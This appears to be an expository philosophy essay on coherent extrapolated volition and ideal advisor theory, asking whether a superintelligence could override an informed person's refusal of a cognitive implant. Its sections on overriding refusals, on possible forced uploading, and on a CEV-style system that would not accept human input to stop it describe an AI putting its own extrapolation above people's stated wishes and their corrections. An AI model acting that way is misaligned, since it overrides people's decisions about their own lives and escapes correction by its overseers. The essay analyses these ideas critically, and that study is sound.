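# Refusing enhancement now, wanting it on reflection: extrapolated preferences and present choices

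## What is the difference between what a person refuses and what they would want?

People sometimes refuse something they would accept if they knew more about it or had longer to think. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could be built to carry out people's requests, but some proposals would have it act on what people would want with more knowledge, a clearer head, or otherwise better conditions. The best known of these is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for the AI research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

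The gap is hardest to deal with when a person refuses an enhancement. Bioethicists usually define an enhancement in roughly this way, as a change to body or mind meant to raise a capacity above its healthy level for that person rather than to treat an illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out that whether an intervention is an enhancement depends on its use. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Enhancements of the mind raise a further difficulty, because they would alter the faculties the person uses to decide whether to accept them.

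### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

An idealized self is an imagined, better-placed version of a real person, such as the Fred who knows where the diamond is. The procedure that produces this self is an idealization. Here it is a very modest one, which adds a single fact and leaves the rest of Fred unchanged. Fred's extrapolated preference is what he would want under such stated better conditions. A present refusal is a decision to say no now, made by a person who is informed of the offer and able to decide.

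Yudkowsky gives several descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A. Fred would have been happier with B, and he will later wish he had chosen it. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and picked A only because of a guess. Had he known which box held the diamond, he would have picked B. All of these descriptions support giving Fred box B, so it hardly matters which of them defines a volition. But they can conflict when the choice is about enhancement. Someone might be glad of a faster mind after getting one, and never regret it, even though their earlier refusal involved no factual mistake.

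Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't settle what a helper should do. The helper could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B unasked, or quietly move the diamond into A. The helper could also let him choose wrongly, so that he takes more care next time. The essay includes all of these options, and they are very different ways of treating Fred.

### The formula

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV is a single long sentence, which he calls poetic, followed by a gloss on each clause. It describes humanity's wish under these conditions:

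- "if we knew more": the extrapolated person has the facts, as Fred would if he could see into box B.
- "thought faster": the person has also had the benefit of more thinking, and Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter, with more neurons if need be.
- "were more the people we wished we were": the extrapolation follows people's own wish to be different. In another example Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who does not hate, and Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of his volition.
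- "had grown up farther together": the AI models people who go on arguing with and influencing one another, not each of them alone in a cell.
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if the future hinges on choices that humanity has yet to make, the AI keeps the options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI looks for agreement, and strength counts as well as numbers, so that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60%.
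- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": a person's volition draws only on those desires that the person would want it to draw on.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite itself, or give way to something else entirely.

The word "coherent" is easy to misread. Yudkowsky explains, in a remark preserved in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* entry, that an extrapolated volition need not be coherent as a whole, and that the AI should act only on the parts that are.

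He also names three ways an extrapolation can be more or less trustworthy, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated preference to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Spread is unpredictability, as when perhaps the best anyone can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he did not. The three can vary separately, so a preference might be perfectly predictable and free of contradiction but still too distant for the person to understand now.

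In 2004 Yudkowsky intended CEV as the initial dynamic of a superintelligence, the first procedure it runs, which may then replace itself with another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, advises against CEV for the first AI that anyone tries to build and reserves it for builders who are extremely confident that they can point a superintelligence at a complicated goal. CEV remains a reference point. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, treats it as a forerunner but drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, list the limits of CEV among the objections their own proposal has to answer.

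### What is good for a person, and what an AI should do

Philosophers used idealized selves to explain what it means for something to be good for someone decades before anyone thought of applying them to machines. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how their answers developed. The simplest is that a thing is good for me if I desire it. This fails because I may desire a strong drug without knowing what it will do to me in ten years. The next answer is that a thing is good for me if I would desire it knowing everything relevant. But a fully informed version of me may have become a rather different person. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's own life go well.

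In the 1986 article *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this by asking a different question. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has full knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to step into A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for A+. In Railton's words, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". This is the best-known form of the ideal advisor theory, which holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, rational version of them would want for them.

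In Railton's example, Lonnie feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear fluids. Considering both, he would want Lonnie to want the fluids. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus advises drinking them. Those facts also explain the advice.

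The change of question matters a good deal for enhancement. A+ already has unlimited powers of thought, so it has no use for a device that speeds up thinking. Similarly, Railton notes that A+ already has all the information there is and wants no more, but might still want A to want more. What A+ would recommend depends on what A is like, so we can't infer from A+'s own brilliance that it would recommend brilliance to A.

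The ideal advisor theory and CEV are similar but have different purposes. Railton defines what is good for a person, and a reader could accept his definition and still think that Lonnie should have his milk if he insists. Yudkowsky is specifying what a powerful machine should do for all of humanity at once. Getting from Railton's definition to Yudkowsky's proposal takes a further premise about when it is right to act on someone's good, or on their extrapolated preference, without their consent. Philosophers also dispute the ideal advisor theory as an account of a person's good. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that an idealized self's wishes need have any force for the actual person.

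### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists what an AI might try to follow. It might follow a person's stated preferences, which include both what they instruct and what they intend by the instruction. It might follow their revealed preferences, inferred from how they behave. It might follow their informed preferences, also called extrapolated preferences, which are what they would want if they were rational and informed. The list also includes the person's interests, meaning what is objectively best for them, and moral values.

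Gabriel finds fault with each. Intentions can rest on bad information. Behaviour fits many different sets of preferences, and it is informative only about choices people actually face. That is a serious limit here, since no clinic yet sells a safe implant that speeds up reasoning. People may also have adapted to a poor situation and learned to want little. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but to find them somebody has to apply a corrective filter to what people say and do, and the AI's designers are then no longer just observing. Interests have a different problem, which also applies to Railton's view. Gabriel notes that the fact that something is in my interest does not settle whether I ought to do it.

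Recent work gives no general reason to trust people's choices more than their words, or the reverse. In an online experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared people's past choices with their written instructions as ways of telling an AI agent what they want. The choices worked better, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Kazeev and Phan think the stated wish is the one to honour in a different kind of case, where people say they want accurate and honest AI but then reward answers that agree with them. Neither result is a reason to discount a plain refusal as such, since "no" is very easy to put into words.

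Companies that build AI already have to combine these standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection", which is an extrapolated preference. It also directs Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is mistaken, Claude may object, but should then try to fix it the user's way.

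### Four people who say no

People can refuse the same offer for different reasons. In a hypothetical case, a clinic offers four healthy adults the same safe implant, which speeds up memory and reasoning. All four understand the offer and are able to decide, and all four refuse.

Ana believes that the implant causes dementia, although the clinic has told her that it does not. Her refusal is the one most like Fred's request for box A, because she wants to keep her mind in good order and is wrong about how to do that. If the evidence would quickly change her mind, her extrapolated yes is a short distance from her present refusal. But the evidence might not change her mind, since people often have a second reason for refusing.

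Ben has his facts right, so there is no obvious error for more knowledge to correct. He values unaided effort, and an idea he has struggled towards for a month is worth more to him than one the implant would let him reach in an afternoon. An idealized Ben would accept the implant only if the idealization changed what he cares about or found something else he cares about more. Even that might not be enough on Railton's version of the test, because Ben-Plus, however quick his own mind, would have to consider how much of the actual Ben's satisfaction comes from doing things slowly.

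Chloe's religion forbids the implant. Her case partly resembles both Ana's and Ben's, because her religion includes claims about the world that could be false and is also a way of life she has made her own. An idealization that treats her faith as a factual belief may give a different answer from one that treats it as part of who she is.

Dev is afraid of surgery and wishes he were not. The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" seems to fit him. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely changed themselves, we would think of the regrets that predictably follow much as we think of Fred's regret over the box, and would count the extrapolation as a short one. But Dev's wish to lose his fear does not imply that he would want the implant once the fear was gone.

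Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all say no to the implant and leave the clinic without it, so an AI that followed stated or revealed preferences would leave all four alone. Differences appear only when someone asks what they would want if something about them were changed, and the answers depend on what is changed. Suppose an AI extrapolated their preferences and found that all four idealized selves would say yes. Which of the four refusals, if any, would it set aside?

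## Would coherent extrapolated volition, as written, override a refusal?

Yudkowsky never discusses a person who turns down an enhancement, but several passages of the 2004 essay are relevant to that case. An AI following some of them would leave Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev alone, while an AI following others could give them the implant. Yudkowsky wrote the passage that seems to help refusers most, then partly withdrew it within two days.

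### Passages that favour the refuser

Yudkowsky argues that, between humans, a helpful friend should not act on Fred's extrapolated preference beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are unreliable at extrapolating one another, and that evolution has made them too ready to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes exceptions, such as parents and children, and calls them dangerous. Under this rule, a doctor who somehow knew that Ben would accept the implant after years of argument would still have to withhold it.

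Yudkowsky proposes a weaker principle for the AI, which is to lean towards caution. Distance, spread and muddle reduce the force of any extrapolated preference, but they should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone can now grasp. That may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, a distant and baffling enthusiasm for implants would not justify giving one to Ben, though it might justify keeping the clinic open.

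Yudkowsky writes that the initial dynamic should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" The "no" he has in mind comes from extrapolated future selves, so this does not promise that Ben's refusal in the clinic will be honored. Ben's own answer enters the calculation separately, at what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero," that is, at zero distance from his present self. It carries some weight in his extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky does not say how much.

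He also thinks a young AI should not guess. If spread and muddle grow too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down. This rule might help Dev if nobody can predict what he would choose once he lost his fear of surgery.

CEV's overall aims are also fairly modest. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to give civilization "emergency first aid" and not to decide their futures for them, and giving four healthy adults a faster memory doesn't fit the description of first aid. He would also prefer a few background rules that are simple enough to learn over a machine that optimizes every detail of people's lives.

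Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, illustrates the appeal of this with money. One AI acts to ensure that you end up with at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you the missing $250. Another gives you a million dollars at the start and leaves you to earn your $999,750 as well. The second AI helps you far more but constrains you less, because every dollar you earn changes the result. Under the first, you would have ended up with a million even if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that people can reasonably want "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", which expresses Ben's position well, since he values unaided effort. Yudkowsky adds that he usually thinks about changing people's surroundings before changing the people.

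But a background rule can also enhance people. Yudkowsky's example of a current rule is that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die, and he would like the opposite. If an AI changed that rule, someone who had turned down an anti-ageing treatment would stop ageing along with everyone else, even though the AI had not managed any individual life. An opt-out would solve this, but he doesn't propose one.

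### Genies, later horror and uploading

Yudkowsky then limits the rule about Fred's protest to humans. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred indignantly orders it to stop answering back. Fred dies, and Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing him this way and shooting him. He writes that "different precautions apply" to humans and genies.

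This case is about a machine that does what Fred asks, so it supports withholding a deadly wish. It doesn't follow that a machine may do something to Fred that he has asked it not to do. Refusers still have a problem, because Yudkowsky sets aside the human rule without replacing it. The two reasons behind that rule may not apply to a superintelligence, which might extrapolate people very well and have no evolved urge to meddle. If those are the only reasons to respect Fred's protest, such an AI has no reason to respect it. A further reason, such as Fred's right to make the final decision about his own life, would still apply, but Yudkowsky does not give one here.

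Another passage goes more directly against the refuser. Yudkowsky writes that a present decision counts, but that the extrapolation may win despite the added distance if the person's future self would "predictably shriek in horror". He also writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He expects direct voting to take over eventually, once people are knowledgeable and wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. On that timetable, Ben's refusal would get its full weight only after he had grown up a good deal further, when he might accept the enhancement.

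However, horror is a demanding standard, and an older Ben who wistfully thinks he might have enjoyed a faster mind does not meet it. The slogan can also protect him, because he might be far more horrified to find that a machine had altered his brain against his will. Yudkowsky himself considers a future lost if robots keep people safe but care nothing for their liberty, as in the story *With Folded Hands*.

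Yudkowsky comes closest to describing compulsory enhancement when he discusses whether the programmers should look at what CEV would do before they switch it on. He imagines how an American of 1800 would react to the America of 2000, and predicts that something about the far future will horrify us however well things go. Perhaps humanity will abandon private property, he suggests, or perhaps everyone will be uploaded, with their minds moved onto computers, "whether they like it or not". His list also includes tentacle monsters, so it is neither a forecast nor a recommendation. But he does not rule out forced uploading, and he argues that our horror at an outcome does not prove it wrong. As checks before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion, he considers having the programmers look at the outcome themselves, vote to scrap the AI, or leave the decision to a person he calls the Last Judge.

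He also wonders whether a future humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. He has infants in mind, but he does not say where the range would begin, and a civilization of greatly enhanced people might not include an unenhanced adult in it.

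### One implant under two descriptions

The lean towards "no" seems to favour refusers if the implant counts as something the AI would do to them, but the implant could equally count as something they will regret having missed. Yudkowsky gives no formula for how quickly distance weakens a preference, so the toy model below and its numbers are invented, and are meant only to show how much the outcome depends on how the implant is described.

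Let the weight of an extrapolated preference be

W = s × rᵈ

where s is its strength, d is its distance from the present person, and r is the share of its force that survives each step of distance. For "do this", r is 0.5. For "you will regret that", r is 0.9. Ben's refusal is at distance zero, so it loses nothing, and its weight is 3. His idealized self favours the implant with strength 10.

| Distance | "Do this" | "You will regret that" | What outweighs the refusal |
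|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 | Both |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.1 | Only the warning |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.9 | Only the warning |
| 11 | 0.005 | 3.1 | Only the warning |
| 12 | 0.002 | 2.8 | Neither |

At distance 5, an AI gives the implant a weight of 0.3 and leaves Ben alone if it sees the implant as a change to impose on him, but gives it a weight of 5.9 and overrides him if it sees it as a way to prevent regret. The implant, Ben and the strength of his idealized preference are the same in both cases. With these numbers, the description determines whether the AI overrides him at every distance from about 1.7 to about 11.4. That range probably contains most informed refusals, because people like Ben have already had the explanation that would have closed a short distance.

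A stronger refusal, with a weight of 7, would win at distance 5 under either description. In the essay, wishes count for more when people hold them with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. If the same applies to present refusals, Chloe's lifelong faith should weigh more than Dev's fear, which he would like to be rid of.

Yudkowsky writes that it should take less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to steer humanity into one. This doesn't settle which description is right, because the width of a slice depends on how one groups the futures. The futures in which Ben has this particular implant are a narrow slice, so giving it to him looks like steering. But someone could describe the same act as ruling out the one future in which Ben's mind never improves, while leaving open all the ways in which it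 might.

A better test is whether the person can reverse the decision. Destroying all the cheesecakes deprives everyone who comes later, but Ben can return to the clinic next year, so a warning of regret doesn't apply well to his refusal. It would apply better if he were close to death and had refused the only treatment for ageing, and it would also apply to a forced, permanent implant. Yudkowsky does not propose this test, although his cheesecake example suggests it.

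We also have to decide whose regret counts. A Ben who never gets the implant may never regret refusing it, and a Ben who does get it may be pleased only because it changed what he cares about. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion to the CEV page, holds that a pill that changes someone's moral beliefs doesn't change the moral facts. It also distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. So an AI could not justify the implant by pointing to approval that the implant produced. It would need a reason that the Ben who refuses would accept as a reason, even if he needed years to follow it.

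### The demotion

All of this assumes that the AI treats "do this" and "you will regret that" differently. Yudkowsky wrote that difference into the initial dynamic, then decided within two days that it mostly did not belong there. He kept the old text and added the correction in a later section, so a reader who stops early will miss it.

He explains that he had confused the initial dynamic, which is meant to find out what humanity wants the AI to become, with what he calls a "Nice Place to Live", a world that CEV would go on running. Caution about change may suit a place to live, but it causes problems in a procedure that is supposed to replace itself, because every improvement has to overcome the same caution. If the first version requires compromise, for instance, people would have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement. He therefore reclassified the rules about agreement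 and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", optional rules that extrapolated humanity might adopt later. The initial dynamic may still include them, but only if they don't make it hard to rewrite.

The preference for a few background rules is also optional. Yudkowsky leaves such rules out of the first program for largely practical reasons. The rules add complexity, are guesses that may be wrong, and are easier to add later than to remove. He also expects a decent initial dynamic to be able to work them out for itself.

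These reasons don't concern people who refuse enhancements, but the change matters a good deal to them. A rule in the initial dynamic would protect Ben from the start, whereas an auxiliary rule protects him only if extrapolated humanity adopts it. Yudkowsky's personal sympathies don't change this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf (Yudkowsky, 2008). He would like a superintelligence to set up better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish. But he thinks he must not program that wish into the AI, because programmers should not impose their own values on it.

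Ben's refusal might still be respected under CEV. In *Re: Collective Volition*, part of a mailing-list exchange about CEV under its earlier name, Yudkowsky (2004) explains that the AI should determine what extrapolated humankind would decide, a broader question than what humankind would want. An idealized Ben could want the implant and still decide, along with everyone else, that nobody should fit it until the actual Ben asks. They could also decide that it should be fitted without his asking.

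### The later restatement

The Arbital restatement leaves out the lean towards "no", along with distance, spread and muddle. Its extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly, and are better able to control or modify themselves. In the toy model, this amounts to setting r at 1 for every preference, so a strength of 10 stays at 10 however far the preference is from anything Ben could now follow.

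Instead, the AI is limited by how far people agree. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but it does not interfere with pizza toppings, on which people differ. Ben's implant might be like the toppings, if most idealized people like fast minds but don't care whether Ben has one. If they came to see ordinary human thinking as a harm that nobody should suffer, such thinking would be more like the poisoned orange juice in another of the page's examples, which a helper should not bring even to someone who asks for it.

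One of the pizza examples is closer to Ben and Chloe's case. Giving a person with confused preferences pepperoni because it would taste best to them, "despite their being vegetarians", is listed among the less helpful things to do. By that standard, a refusal based on values should stand even when overriding it would bring more enjoyment. The example doesn't settle what to do if the vegetarian's idealized self would eat the pepperoni, which is the situation that corresponds to Ben's.

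Arbital advises against CEV for a first AI, partly because an open-ended, autonomous mission is harder to make safe than a limited job. The goal also refers back to itself, and even phrases such as "know more" are full of value judgements, so the builders might first need an AI that could reliably understand what they meant. The first system should probably be a Task AGI, a very capable AI that carries out limited tasks, and people could agree to attempt CEV afterwards. While a Task AGI was the most powerful system, Ben's refusal might be safe simply because nobody had given the AI the task of improving him.

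Yudkowsky is blunter in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published by MIRI and last updated in 2025. He calls CEV "unworkable" on a first try because human values are too complicated to teach an AI that way. A successful CEV-style system, he writes, would pursue exactly what people's extrapolated selves want, and so would not accept human input trying to stop it. Ben could not halt such a machine by telling it no. His refusal would protect him only if the machine's goal already gave it enough weight, and both the 2004 essay and the restatement leave that to what extrapolated humanity decides about people who refuse.

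## Does a wiser version of a person have to be an enhanced one?

Suppose an AI has to work out whether Ben would still refuse the implant if he were wiser. Under CEV, it would model a Ben who knew more and thought faster, and Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include having more neurons. The implant speeds up memory and reasoning, so the imagined Ben whose opinion counts already has much of what the actual Ben refused.

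Step by step, the worry is this:

1. Ben refuses a device that would make his mind faster.
2. To check the refusal, the AI imagines him with a faster and larger mind.
3. Living with such a mind can change what a person cares about, as well as how well they reason.
4. The imagined Ben approves of the implant.
5. He may approve because he has understood something about the actual Ben's life, or only because of what the AI added at step 2. His approval doesn't tell us which.

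The argument depends on step 3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also worked on *Claude's Constitution*, explains the problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. The essay examines the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would value it after some idealization. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into its goal slot. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the slot still held the same words. People have no such slot. Our values are tangled up with our beliefs and habits of thought. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into a definite set of values, but we have no original copy to compare the result with.

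The imagined Ben may still be right to favor enhancement, just as someone who came to love string quartets only because of music lessons may be right about the quartets. But his approval is weaker evidence than it looks. His disapproval would be stronger evidence, because he would have the faster mind and still think the actual Ben should do without it.

There is some reason to think a wiser version of a person must be an enhanced one. In an article on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 compared CEV with ideal advisor theory. They discuss the philosopher David Sobel's objection that an idealized self might think its ordinary counterpart so limited that it would be better off dead, much as we might think of ourselves after severe brain damage. One reader replied that the idealized self would instead advise raising the ordinary person to its own level,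 which the reader argued must be possible because making the advisor already required it. If idealized selves reason this way, we can predict that Ben's will advise him to accept enhancement.

In a comment under the same article, Yudkowsky suggests that Sobel's objection may stem from loss aversion. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. If the actual Ben would count the extra speed as a gain of 10, an enhanced Ben might count going without it as a loss of 20 to 25. Yudkowsky would put these comparisons on one consistent scale before asking the idealized self for advice. That would remove this distortion, but it wouldn't help if the faster mind had also stopped caring about the month of struggle that Ben values.

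### More time or more mind

Part of the problem is avoidable, because thinking for longer doesn't require extra neurons. Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to fetch a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see, after an extra week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. A computer could run a model of Ben a thousand times faster than life. If it ran his simulated surroundings at the same rate, he would have the same thoughts as he would at normal speed and notice nothing unusual. Two weeks of this would give him about 38 years of reflection.

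The clause about knowing more reintroduces enhancement. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. Ten million books of 80,000 words each contain 800 billion words. At that rate, Ben would need about 18,000 years to read them, and with an ordinary memory he would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end.

Carlsmith therefore thinks that a person with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines his own version, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that it is a bit like happiness and perhaps like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe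 tells him this would be a terrible mistake. By definition, Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a vastly more intelligent being that used to be the dog. It seems strange to give that being much authority over what the dog "truly values", and he wonders what would make humans different.

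### Choosing the idealization

If there are many ways to idealize a person, something has to determine which one counts. Carlsmith considers three possibilities.

One possibility is that some procedure is the right one, whatever anybody thinks of it. Carlsmith's best candidate is full information. It corrects mistakes, such as Ana's belief that the implant causes dementia, and leaves nothing more to learn about the world. But it leads to galaxy Joe. The result may also depend on the order in which the person learns things, and facts alone don't settle what to want. A fully informed Ben still has to weigh effort against achievement. Designers could help him by adding empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm temper, but each addition reflects somebody's view of what makes a good judge. Carlsmith asks, for instance, why it should be a cool hour and not a hot one. Extra neurons raise the same question,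 at least if Ben doesn't need them to take in the facts.

We could instead use the procedure that the person actually favours. CEV does this in part when it appeals to "the people we wished we were". Ben could then ask for more time and decline a bigger mind. Carlsmith has three objections. First, people are often torn about how they would like to improve. Second, the approach gives their wishes about procedure authority over all their other wishes, without justification. Third, it implies that people can't be mistaken about procedure. Ana, for example, might choose one that never exposed her to the evidence on dementia.

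The remaining possibility is to use the procedure that the person would favour once idealized. This is circular, like telling a group to use the best voting system to choose its voting system. We could escape the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting person would endorse, but Carlsmith replies that "self-ratification is too cheap". If someone can brainwash you into wanting only paperclips, they can probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

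Requiring further checks doesn't obviously help. Suppose ten copies of Joe think for a thousand years, and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. Any stopping point looks arbitrary, since we could just as well require a hundred copies or a billion years.

### Two procedures for Ben

Let P(Ben) be the idealized version of Ben that a procedure P produces. P ratifies itself if P(Ben), when asked how Ben should be idealized, chooses P.

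Procedure A gives Ben all the evidence about the implant and speeds up his mind, but not the world around him. Problems that used to take him a month now take an afternoon. At first he misses the struggle, but then he finds harder problems and stops missing it. A(Ben) recommends the implant. He also recommends procedure A, because he thinks nobody can judge a fast mind without having had one.

Procedure B gives Ben the same evidence and 38 years to reflect at his ordinary capacity. He argues with friends who have the implant and friends who don't, considers whether his love of effort is only pride, and decides that it isn't. B(Ben) recommends refusing the implant. He also recommends procedure B, because he thinks a person who has got used to speed can no longer judge the value of slowness.

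Each procedure produces a Ben who endorses it, and neither Ben's verdict refutes the other's. Each can say that the other reached his verdict because of a defect in how the AI made him, and both could be right. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, two of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors build on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Both claims fit this case closely.

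Sobel considers an advisor who lives each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and finally recovers all the memories. But for an advisor who has also thought fast, remembering a life of slow thought may be very unlike living it, and Sobel thinks the process might drive the advisor insane. An advisor who could hold all those memories would also need a larger mind than Ben's, and so would have to be enhanced.

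In a paper reviewed by Norlin (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati argues that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would be too changeable to have a personality of its own, and so could not prefer either life. Norlin replies that she has shown such an advisor to be hard to imagine, but not impossible.

Yudkowsky comments under the LessWrong article that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He leans towards having the AI model how he would judge future experiences by his current values, including the experience of satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. On that approach, A(Ben)'s enthusiasm is information about what the implant does to people, and the Ben who values effort decides how much weight to give it. This is much closer to procedure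 B.

### Ways out of the circle

A simpler charge of circularity is that nobody can extrapolate a wiser person without first knowing what wisdom is. Yudkowsky answers this fairly well in his comments. A philosophy student who tells a chess programmer that the program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones, doesn't help, because the programmer needs a test for winning that a computer can run. Similarly, an AI could add true beliefs to its model of a person, run the model for longer, and give it more knowledge of itself and perhaps some choices about how to change. The AI can do all this without a definition of wisdom and leave questions about wisdom until afterwards, since the starting procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one.

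This reply still works even if full information is more than a human mind can hold, because the instructions don't require the present person to understand the result. But procedures A and B can also be specified without the word "wise", and they still give different answers. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he is content with any that gives people a nice place to live. Ben has more reason to care which one is chosen, because one of them involves putting an implant in his head.

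**Adding only information** works well for Ana, who needs one fact. Norlin distinguishes knowing everything there is to know about one's options from knowing everything one is capable of knowing. Under the second standard, the idealized person can stay unenhanced. Carlsmith's favourite advisor is roughly of this kind. It is an imagined ghost of himself that has endless patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and can replay history with changes. The ghost isn't much more intelligent than he is, can't modify itself, and understands nothing that his own brain couldn't, and he trusts it more because it is so ordinary.

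A ghost of Ben could follow a thousand people with implants and a thousand without them, for their whole lives. He would surely be wiser than Ben about this decision, so a person can gain much wisdom without enhancement. But he would see the thinking of the people with implants only from outside, and some ideas may require holding more in mind at once than an unenhanced person can, however much time he has. If the best reason to accept the implant is one of those ideas, the ghost will miss it.

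**Asking whether the actual person recognizes the conditions.** In 1996, Rosati proposed a test of this kind that anything must pass to count as good for a person. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) explains its two parts. First, the person would want the thing for their actual self if they were judging under ideal conditions. Second, under "ordinary optimal conditions" the person cares about what they would want under those ideal ones. Ordinary optimal conditions require only that the person is not asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion.

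The second part of the test helps with the circularity because the enhanced judge can no longer vouch for himself. If Ben, awake and calm, sees no reason to care what a man with extra neurons would want for him, A(Ben)'s approval fails the test. The test can still work when full information exceeds Ben's mind, because he can care about a verdict reached under conditions he doesn't understand, as a patient may trust a surgeon. But his trust would then depend heavily on how someone described those conditions, since "you would know everything" is much more inviting than "your brain would be the size of a galaxy".

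Hawkins rejects the test as a requirement on what is good for people. She argues that people disagree about which conditions deserve authority, and that some accept poor ones. Her example is Miserable Martha, an artist who could take a drug that would end her recurrent depressions but also change her personality somewhat and make her art worse. If Martha's best possible life is one with the drug, Hawkins still sees no guarantee that Martha would be moved to take it on a good day and with all the facts. Sarch (2010) also argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this kind of requirement succeeds. These objections are to a theory of what is good for someone, so even if they are right, an AI's designers could still require Ben's recognition before the AI relies on a simulated version of him.

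**Requiring agreement across many procedures.** Carlsmith points out that his possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them wants to eat bricks. He could conclude from this agreement that spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake, even if no single self had special authority. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament in which versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. They add that the members may need to be chosen carefully, since a random selection could consist largely of versions driven mad by the extrapolation.

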